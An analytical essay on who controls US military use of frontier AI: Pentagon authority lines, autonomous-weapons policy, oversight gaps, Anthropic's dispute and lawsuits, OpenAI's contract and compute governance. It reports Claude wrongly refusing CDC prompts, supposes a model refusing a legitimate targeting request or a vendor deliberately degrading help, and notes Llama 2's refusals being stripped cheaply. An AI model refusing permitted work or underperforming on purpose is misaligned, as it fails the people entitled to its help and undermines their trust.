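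Forethought also suggests that AI researchers organise as the atomic scientists did, with shared red lines and the threat of a boycott. AI researchers have bargaining power because companies pay a great deal to keep them. But the atomic scientists were asking Congress for a public agency with legal powers, whereas a boycott mainly puts pressure on an employer, and the Pentagon can switch to another company. Even the agency that the scientists won in 1946 had limited control. Within five years, a president was transferring some of its bombs to the military without asking it first.

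## Who inside the Pentagon decides how AI is used?

The civilians who decide how soldiers use frontier models mostly work inside the Pentagon, and they divide the job among several offices with different bosses. One office may buy a model, another may build it into equipment, and a third may use it in a war. Unlike the atomic bomb, frontier models have never had a civilian custodian outside the Pentagon.

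### Two lines of authority

By law, orders for military operations go from the president to the defence secretary, and from the secretary to the head of a **combatant command**. Each command covers one region, such as the Middle East, or one kind of operation, such as cyber warfare. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, advises the president and may pass on orders, but he commands no forces. White House staff are not in the chain of command either, so the White House's new "Super Intelligence Force" could give a combatant commander orders only if the president added it to the chain, which the statute allows.

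The Army, Navy and Air Force departments are outside this chain. Each has its own civilian secretary and recruits, trains and equips the forces that combatant commanders use. Congress strengthened this separation in the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 because the services had kept so much control over their forces that commanders in the field struggled to make them work together.

| Who | What they do with a model | Whom they answer to |
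|---|---|---|
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Buys and hosts it for the whole department | The defence secretary |
| Army, Navy and Air Force departments | Build it into equipment and train people to use it | Their own secretaries, then the defence secretary |
| Combatant commands | Use it in operations | The defence secretary directly |

Suppose the Army buys a model to sort drone footage and a command in the Middle East uses it. The command's analysts notice that it mistakes water trucks for fuel trucks. Their commander can stop using the model but cannot order the Army to fix it. The Army's engineers, who can fix it, do not see the footage and may not hear about the error for weeks. If the two sides disagree about how serious the error is, the dispute has to go up to the defence secretary's office. An advantage of this separation is that the people who decide whether a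 system is ready are not the ones in a hurry to use it.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, follows the same division. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's current public text, assigns the design and testing of the weapons to the service secretaries and requires combatant commanders to use them in ways that fit their design, testing and approval. The head of Special Operations Command has both sets of duties because that command develops its own equipment.

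### From the contract to the keyboard

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is the most important buyer of general-purpose models. He oversees the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which the department formed in late 2021 by merging several other offices. It reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when it moved under the research and engineering office. A defence official promised that the change would "not create additional review layers", according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The AI office includes a small division that promotes responsible use of AI, so Michael is now responsible for speeding up adoption and also oversees the people who might slow it down.

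Michael has less power over the military departments than his title suggests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that his office cannot certify the departments' budgets, The Washington Times (2026) reported. He therefore has little guarantee that the research they fund matches his priorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026).

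GenAI.mil avoids this problem by giving users access to models without any service having to buy them. The platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and could reach more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. ChatGPT and Grok joined on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Users of the ChatGPT version can set up their own assistants for repetitive tasks such as filling in travel forms.

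Because the tool is so general, its users make many of the decisions about what it is for. Michael described using it to draft the reports that Congress requires every year, and said a report that would take 200 hours of staff time now takes five (Fortune, 2026). He has a reason to want help, since Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. But Congress relies on these reports to learn what the department is doing, and someone who spends five hours on a report is less likely to notice an awkward fact than someone who spends 200.

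In May 2026 the vendors agreed to supply their models on classified networks, where a model may be only one part of a larger system. Claude, for instance, is reportedly built into the Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform made by the software company Palantir. The officials who clear such a system for a classified network mainly assess its security. The command's staff then choose which data to give it and what to ask it.

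### One officer with two jobs

Cyber Command is a combatant command. The National Security Agency (NSA) is also part of the Pentagon, but it is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Since Cyber Command began work in 2010, its commander has also led the NSA. When President Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh in April 2025, both organisations lost their leader.

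A shared leader can quickly settle conflicts between the NSA and Cyber Command. For example, an NSA team that has spent years secretly reading a foreign ministry's email does not want a military team to crash the ministry's servers. But the arrangement leaves that decision to one person. Spying and fighting also come under different laws and congressional committees, and outsiders find it harder to tell which is happening when the same person directs both. Congress has still been wary of a split, and a 2016 law bars the Pentagon from separating the two posts until the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff certify that doing so would not put Cyber Command's effectiveness at unacceptable risk.

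President Trump gave the NSA more AI work on 2 June 2026, when he signed an executive order on early government access to new frontier models. Under the order, the NSA runs classified tests of what a model can do in cyber operations, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A developer can give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Pentagon shares the work with the Treasury and the departments of Homeland Security and Commerce, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

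The executive order lets military agencies examine a new model early only if its developer agrees. WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) explains that the scheme is voluntary and creates no licensing requirement. A month of testing also does not give an agency a contract to use the model in operations.

Three days later Trump signed a broader memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs the defence secretary, working through the NSA's director, to help produce standard methods for testing national security AI. The NSA must also develop partnerships with AI companies. These partnerships may include joint exercises in attacking the companies' models and help with vetting their staff.

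Suppose a model under test finds an unknown flaw in software that both American hospitals and a foreign army use. The NSA's defensive staff would probably want the manufacturer to fix it, while Cyber Command might prefer to keep it secret and use it to get into the foreign army's network. A White House process decides such cases, but the same officer leads both the NSA, which brings the flaw to that process, and Cyber Command.

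### Weapons that choose their own targets

Directive 3000.09 is the strictest internal rule the Pentagon has for military AI. It requires a special review for many **autonomous weapons**, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The review has two stages:

1. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must all approve the weapon.
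2. Before the forces can use it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will stop an attack or request instructions if it cannot finish it within the intended time and area. They also check that lawyers have examined the weapon and, at the second stage, that somebody will monitor it after delivery. If engineers later change its algorithms or intended targets substantially, it needs a new review. Two of the three reviewers at each stage are civilians, and any of them can refuse. For this one kind of weapon, the directive gives civilians the assertive control that Feaver described for nuclear weapons.

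Several kinds of weapon do not need the review, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has picked and supervised systems that shoot down missiles or drones aimed at a base or ship. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, so Cyber Command could build software that chooses its own targets without asking the three reviewers.

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines 17 terms, including "operator", but not this phrase. One commander might think it means approving every strike, while another might think it is enough to choose the area and the hour, then release forty drones to find the tanks. Both could claim to comply. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", and neither did the previous version, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old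 Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Some flexibility makes sense, since nobody can approve each shot of a gun that has four seconds to stop a missile. But without a definition, reviewers have to decide case by case what "appropriate" means.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. It is narrower than it sounds, because the waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements to test the weapon and have lawyers examine it. The waiver does, however, let one civilian decide in place of three officials who could each veto the weapon.

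The public record does not show how well the review works. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. Four years later, Breaking Defense (2023) still could not tell whether any had. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or perhaps officials had waived the review each time.

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and then review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Hegseth that a rapid rewrite could put American troops and allies at risk if it cut testing short or limited commanders' judgement. No new version seems to have become public by late October. The directive is department policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Some members of Congress want to put it into law.

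### Models that give advice

A general-purpose model on a classified network usually helps people make decisions rather than firing weapons itself. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how this could work in targeting. AI agents combine intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target starts to move, the analyst asks for new options, and the system offers a plan with a bigger bomb and a revised estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh the extra risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes.

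People make every choice in this example, but from options the software has already narrowed down. If it shows the analyst ten targets out of 400, she has no easy way to find out why it left out the other 390. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also worry that people under time pressure will stop checking, and that a model may understate civilian harm because its users prefer low numbers.

Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons, so it does not apply to a model that writes target lists at a headquarters. If engineers built the same function into a weapon, the directive would apply, but the weapon would count as semi-autonomous as long as an operator picked the targets. Neither the model nor the weapon would need the three reviewers' approval.

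The memo proposes extending the directive to these systems. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each attack, and operators would have to review every AI-generated target at every stage. The system would also have to keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning. The logs are the easiest requirement to defend, because they add little work and a later investigator would need them. Reviewing every target at every stage would use up much of the time the system is supposed to save, and in a fast campaign operators could easily end up clicking to approve targets without examining them.

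The Pentagon has written rules of this kind for software developers. An instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to approve changes to safety-critical functions. Developers must also record which models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Programmers who use AI to write military software therefore have clearer instructions than analysts who use it to rank targets.

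General-purpose models had their own rules for a time. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, and his administration published a framework with it that forbade certain uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, and required extra safeguards for high-impact uses. NSPM-11 rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". It ordered a replacement policy within 90 days, with reporting requirements, and a separate classified annex.

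NSPM-11 says that national security agencies may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and it holds commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismisses such language as lip service. That is harsh, but a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, and the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court.

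Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 pushed in the same direction. It announced that the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force. In addition to the "any lawful use" rule for vendors, it set a goal of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release and created a board that can waive internal requirements that no statute imposes. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implies that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. These decisions are an exercise of civilian control, because an elected president's appointee told the armed forces to move faster. In Feaver's terms, an officer who delays deployment because he thinks a model needs more testing is shirking.

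### Who checks?

In 2021 the Pentagon adopted six principles for responsible AI, which call for oversight, verification and monitoring of systems in use. It issued them in a memo, which is "not a department instruction", according to Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of how well the Pentagon follows them (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

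The GAO published its findings on 14 October 2026. The division that promotes the principles had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest. As of April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). A council meant to coordinate the work stopped meeting in late 2024 and did not resume until August 2025. During that gap, officials in four parts of the department had problems that they thought more collaboration could have eased.

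The GAO also surveyed officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to show much about the rest, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are more worrying. Reviewers of autonomous weapons must check that each AI weapon is consistent with the responsible-AI plan, so even the strict rule depends partly on a plan that is nearly half unfinished. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and to give the council a charter.

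The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has lost far more people. It checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and Congress made it independent of the officials who develop them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He expected to save $300 million a year. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list in 2025, according to Legis1, or nearly six for each remaining civilian post.

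By February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes for new weapons. The office's staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. A small office can still examine some programmes well, but it has to leave more of them to the services building them.

NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as the people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Commanders usually ask military lawyers whether an objective is lawful. Other Pentagon officials are not allowed to interfere with the independent advice of the services' top lawyers, but the president and the secretary can replace those lawyers, as they did in the Army and Air Force in February 2025. That September, Hegseth agreed to lend the Justice Department up to 600 military lawyers as temporary immigration judges. The armed forces have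 several thousand lawyers, so the loan did not necessarily leave any command without advice.

The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate misuse of AI across the department. But if an investigation involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans, the law lets the defence secretary stop it to protect national security, as long as Congress is told. Much of what a command does with a model on a classified network would fall into those categories. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen of his counterparts at other agencies without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

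Inspectors also depend on people inside a command to tell them where to look. In September 2025 Hegseth told the country's senior officers that there would be no more anonymous complaints. If he carries this out, an analyst who thinks her commander is misusing a model will have to give her name to report it.

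## Can AI companies limit military use of their models?

An AI company is outside the chain of command, so its staff can object to how a commander uses a model without risking a military career. But they can object only to uses they know about, and once the model is on a classified network, they may first learn of a misuse from a journalist.

### Four ways to refuse

An AI company can write limits into its contract, train the model to refuse certain requests, withhold updates, or close the customer's account. How well each of these works depends mostly on who operates the computers running the model.

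| Means | On the vendor's own servers | On an isolated government network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The vendor can check them against its records | They still bind the customer, but the vendor cannot see a breach |
| Trained refusals | They work, and the vendor can adjust them | They work until the customer replaces the model |
| Withheld updates | The customer stays on the old model | The same |
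| Account closure | Use stops at once | No effect on a copy already delivered |

Trained refusals are the only technical limit that stays with a model's weights wherever they are run, and they are crude. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. A model has little information besides the text it is given, so it cannot check whether the user is a disease researcher or whether a judge has signed a warrant.

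If an AI company withholds updates after a dispute with a military customer, this limits the customer's use only slowly, because the delivered model keeps running and gradually falls behind newer ones.

Closing an account is much faster, and Microsoft has partly cut off a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

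Microsoft had looked at its own business records, such as how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands, and said it had not read the customer's files. It could check these records because the data was on its machines. In an earlier review, in May, Microsoft had found no breach of its terms and had acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. In Feaver's terms, the journalists were the fire alarm. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data within days of the first story and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, so the surveillance may have continued after Microsoft ended its own part in it.

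### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic could not have done the same to the Pentagon, because it had no access to the models once it had delivered them. Its limits on their use were contract terms, and for a long time the department did not seem to mind them. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was already looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

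That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for limiting the use of Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not yet reliable enough to do the job safely, and a mistake could be very grave. He objected to mass surveillance mainly on legal grounds, because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. A model might also gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models could resolve the first objection, but the second would remain until the law changed.

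Amodei and Emil Michael traded emails and draft clauses from December 2025 until early March. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering to allow exceptions, but Michael took the need to ask as a claim to approve operations. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Still, a commander would understandably not want to call a company for permission while missiles are in the air.

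On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. Together, these threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

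Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. President Trump announced his government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline. Hegseth then ordered the designation and told every company that does business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed the order to companies.

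On 2 March, one business day after the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page memo to justify it, warning that Anthropic was hostile and could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and said he thought they were "very close".

### Two lawsuits

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear a challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). (CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in that court.) Anthropic challenged Hegseth's use of the other statute, section 3252, before Judge Lin in San Francisco,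 along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. It filed both cases on 9 March.

Lin blocked the orders and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. Her injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February but still allowed the Pentagon to switch vendors by ordinary means. In Washington, a three-judge panel refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA exclusion. It weighed the needs of a military at war against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

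On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The designation also did not meet the requirements of section 3252. By then the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could access a deployed model and argued instead that it might poison a future version. Lin found nothing to suggest that it would, and noted that the Pentagon decides whether to install each new version. The Pentagon's rules also required its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, had assessed it instead. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers.

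On 25 September the D.C. Circuit panel upheld the FASCSA exclusion. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao were in the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

### Why did the two statutes give opposite results?

The two statutes define supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may do these things, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq.

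The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with or without a bad motive, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. It therefore asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as CCIA quotes the opinion. If a company openly trained its model to refuse to pick targets unless a person was supervising, it would pose no risk under section 3252 as Lin read it, because the company is not an adversary and is subverting nothing. Under the majority's reading of FASCSA, the same company has arranged the model's behaviour to deny the military a function, and its openness makes no difference.

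Henderson thought Congress wrote FASCSA to target "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor able to enforce a limit the Pentagon finds unreasonable would certainly count as a risk, even if it had done nothing underhand. At the hearing in May, she had called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

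The wording partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" next to only one verb, which suggests that the others do not require malice. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and readers usually take such a phrase to cover similar acts. The consequences favour Henderson. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether supply chain risks now include a logistics firm that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that will cut off a customer for not paying its bills.

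The difference in wording explains only part of the courts' disagreement. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, but the majority found "no causal connection" between them. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. The courts considered the same events, but not exactly the same order. Anthropic's refusal explains fairly well why the Pentagon would exclude it from defence contracts, which is what the FASCSA order did. It does not explain why Hegseth, in the order Lin reviewed, would forbid a defence contractor to use Claude for its own payroll.

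The courts also described the evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied on two incidents: Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. In Lin's account, the first was a problem the CDC had with the commercial version of Claude, which Anthropic helped fix. The second was a question an unnamed Anthropic executive asked a software supplier, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. If Lin's account is right, the incidents are weak evidence that Claude would fail soldiers in a war.

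The September ruling matters to vendors mainly because it counted Anthropic's model training against the company. Trained refusals are the only technical limit that remains after a model is delivered, and a company that relies on them now gives the Pentagon a legal reason to exclude it.

### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026,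 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Full appeals courts rarely grant requests like Anthropic's. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full D.C. Circuit probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to predict from, but a dissent and a conflicting decision in California also help Anthropic's chances.

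In California, the government had appealed the March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Reporters expected the government to appeal the August ruling as well, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*.

For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence contracts, but Lin's ruling still blocks the wider orders. The FASCSA exclusion applies contract by contract, so a firm that makes radar parts for the Pentagon can generally still use Claude in unrelated business. As of mid-October the department had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly, according to Steptoe.

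### What OpenAI and seven others agreed to

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, according to *Judge* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI published some of the contract's wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, the term Anthropic had refused. It bars the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also requires intelligence work on private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333. The department may not use the models for domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit.

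Taken literally, the last clause forbids only what is already illegal, so the exceptions to the Posse Comitatus Act also apply to the contract. If a president invoked the Insurrection Act and soldiers began policing a city, the contract would let them use the model for that work. The officials who told troops in Los Angeles that crowd control fell under a "constitutional exception" could claim the same exception for software that tracks a crowd.

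The clause could still help with enforcement, the Act's main weakness. A contract gives one more party a reason to complain, and perhaps grounds to stop supplying the model. OpenAI might notice a breach, since it says it runs the safety software and has security-cleared staff involved. But to enforce the clause, it would have to accuse its customer of breaking a criminal law, knowing what happened to Anthropic after a much milder disagreement.

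Two other terms go further. OpenAI says the contract fixes the surveillance and weapons rules as they stood when it signed, so a later loosening of Directive 3000.09 would not loosen the contract. Within days, after heavy criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency had claimed that it could search such data without a warrant, so the contract is stricter on this point than the government's reading of the law. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, so an officer who searches a city's phone records for foreign agents can say that he did not set out to watch Americans.

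The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies for classified networks are all for "lawful operational use". The phrase does not rule out extra terms, since OpenAI says it has kept its limits on military use. But some of the eight companies have little ability to refuse a use, because a company cannot cut off someone who has downloaded its model's weights. NVIDIA publishes the weights of its own models, and Reflection, a start-up, set out to do the same.

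### Should a vendor be able to refuse?

The Pentagon's case against vendor limits has three premises:

1. Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide which lawful things the armed forces do.
2. A vendor that can block a lawful use takes part of that decision away from them.
3. A refusal in the middle of an operation can cost lives.

If all three are true, a vendor should accept every lawful use or not sell to the military at all.

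Nobody in the dispute denied that the government controls military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April order that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Amodei had already written that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. They disagreed about the word "lawful". When Congress has debated a practice and allowed it, a company that blocks it is overruling elected lawmakers. But Congress never voted to let a model work out where everyone at a protest lives. Such a practice may be lawful only because no statute mentions it, and then the executive's own lawyers decide whether to allow it, usually in secret.

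The second premise is stronger than Anthropic's case makes it seem, because many people sympathise with the company's two limits and another vendor's may be worse. A company could train its model to give poor help in defending an ally its founder dislikes, or to give poor help in order to protect a country where it sells a lot of software. Musk's refusal to provide Starlink service for a Ukrainian attack showed that a supplier's private judgement can stop an operation. A rule that vendors must accept all lawful uses would guard against these companies too, and officials could apply it without deciding whose moral objections deserve respect.

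Before the designation, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate supporters, gave the usual reply in *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), describing the quarrel as a disagreement over a purchase. Companies choose what to sell and on what terms, and aerospace contractors already attach safety limits to their products. The military can buy from somebody else. Hegseth had made the same point at the February meeting when he mentioned his many other vendors, which matters because a company with rivals has little power to veto military use.

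However, changing suppliers takes time. Other companies had built Claude into products that the military was using, and the Pentagon still relied on it in the war with Iran. During the months of transition, Anthropic's terms applied to work that the department could not easily move to another supplier. This gave the Pentagon a good reason to insist on a smooth handover, which Amodei had repeatedly offered, but a much weaker reason to label Anthropic a security risk.

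The third premise applies mostly to trained refusals. Suppose an analyst asks a model to match a missile launch with known enemy units, and the model refuses because it misclassifies the request as forbidden. She has no time to contest the refusal. Katsas worried at the hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Government lawyers told Lin that models are too large and opaque to inspect like hardware.

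All of this is true of every frontier model, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other. Before the Pentagon installs a version, it tests it on tasks similar to the intended ones, and the delivered copy does not change afterwards. If a vendor states its limits and the tests confirm them, a commander can plan around them, much as he plans around the range of an aircraft. Surprise refusals are more dangerous, and a vendor should have to fix them, as Anthropic did for the CDC. A model that never refuses is also a risk, because it may target a school bus as confidently as a missile launcher, which was Amodei's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

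The scope of the limits also matters. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ban "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and asked who supplies the department if not weapons developers (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). Such terms would seriously restrict a defence supplier. They are also much broader than the two limits in Lin's account of the negotiations, in which Anthropic had agreed to drop nearly all its other restrictions.

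Castro wants Congress to set the limits because a company can drop its conditions under pressure, while a statute would bind every supplier and administration until lawmakers changed it. He is right that neither a chief executive nor a defence secretary should decide alone how far the army may watch citizens. But Congress had not set them by February 2026, and a company with a contract to sign could not wait for it to act.

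The strongest argument against Hegseth's charge that Anthropic had a "veto" is that the Pentagon could buy from other companies. This is also why Anthropic's limits did so little to restrain the Pentagon. By September, most of the classified work had gone to other companies. If every frontier developer insisted on the same two limits, they would amount to a veto, because the military would have no other supplier.

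## Who controls the computing power behind military AI?

Even if every frontier developer refused the same uses, the Pentagon could download an open-weight model and run it without being bound by a vendor's terms. But it would still need someone to make the chips, supply the electricity and pay for both, and whoever runs the data centre can usually deny the military access.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, gives three reasons besides visibility why compute is easier to control than software or data. Owners can keep other people off their machines, inspectors can count the chips and measure how much work they do, and the most advanced chips are scarce because only a few companies can make them. None of this applies to model weights that someone has already published.

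### Running, retraining and training

A military command could run one copy of a very large model on a single server, though it would need many more to serve thousands of people at once. The chips that do the arithmetic, called accelerators, have to hold the model's weights in their memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If each accelerator has 190 gigabytes of memory, six can hold the weights, and a server with eight has room left for the users' text.

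A military can also **retrain** an open-weight model by continuing its training on new examples, such as artillery manuals or old intelligence reports. This can be cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2 with one accelerator and less than $200. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a Llama model into a military assistant called ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta could not cut off the researchers' access because they had their own copy of the model.

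Training a frontier model from scratch is a much bigger job. Two rules of thumb give a rough idea of the difference:

- **training:** operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data
- **running:** operations ≈ 2 × number of weights × number of tokens in the answer

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a trillion-weight model on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. Writing a 1,000-token answer with it takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, so training uses as much compute as 50 billion answers. If all 1.3 million users of GenAI.mil asked for 100 such answers a day, they would need more than a year to use that much compute.

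The accelerators in a training run also must constantly exchange results, so they normally sit close together on a very fast network. The Pentagon's existing machines are poorly suited to this. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes them as "fragmented, disconnected" clusters that different offices bought as needed.

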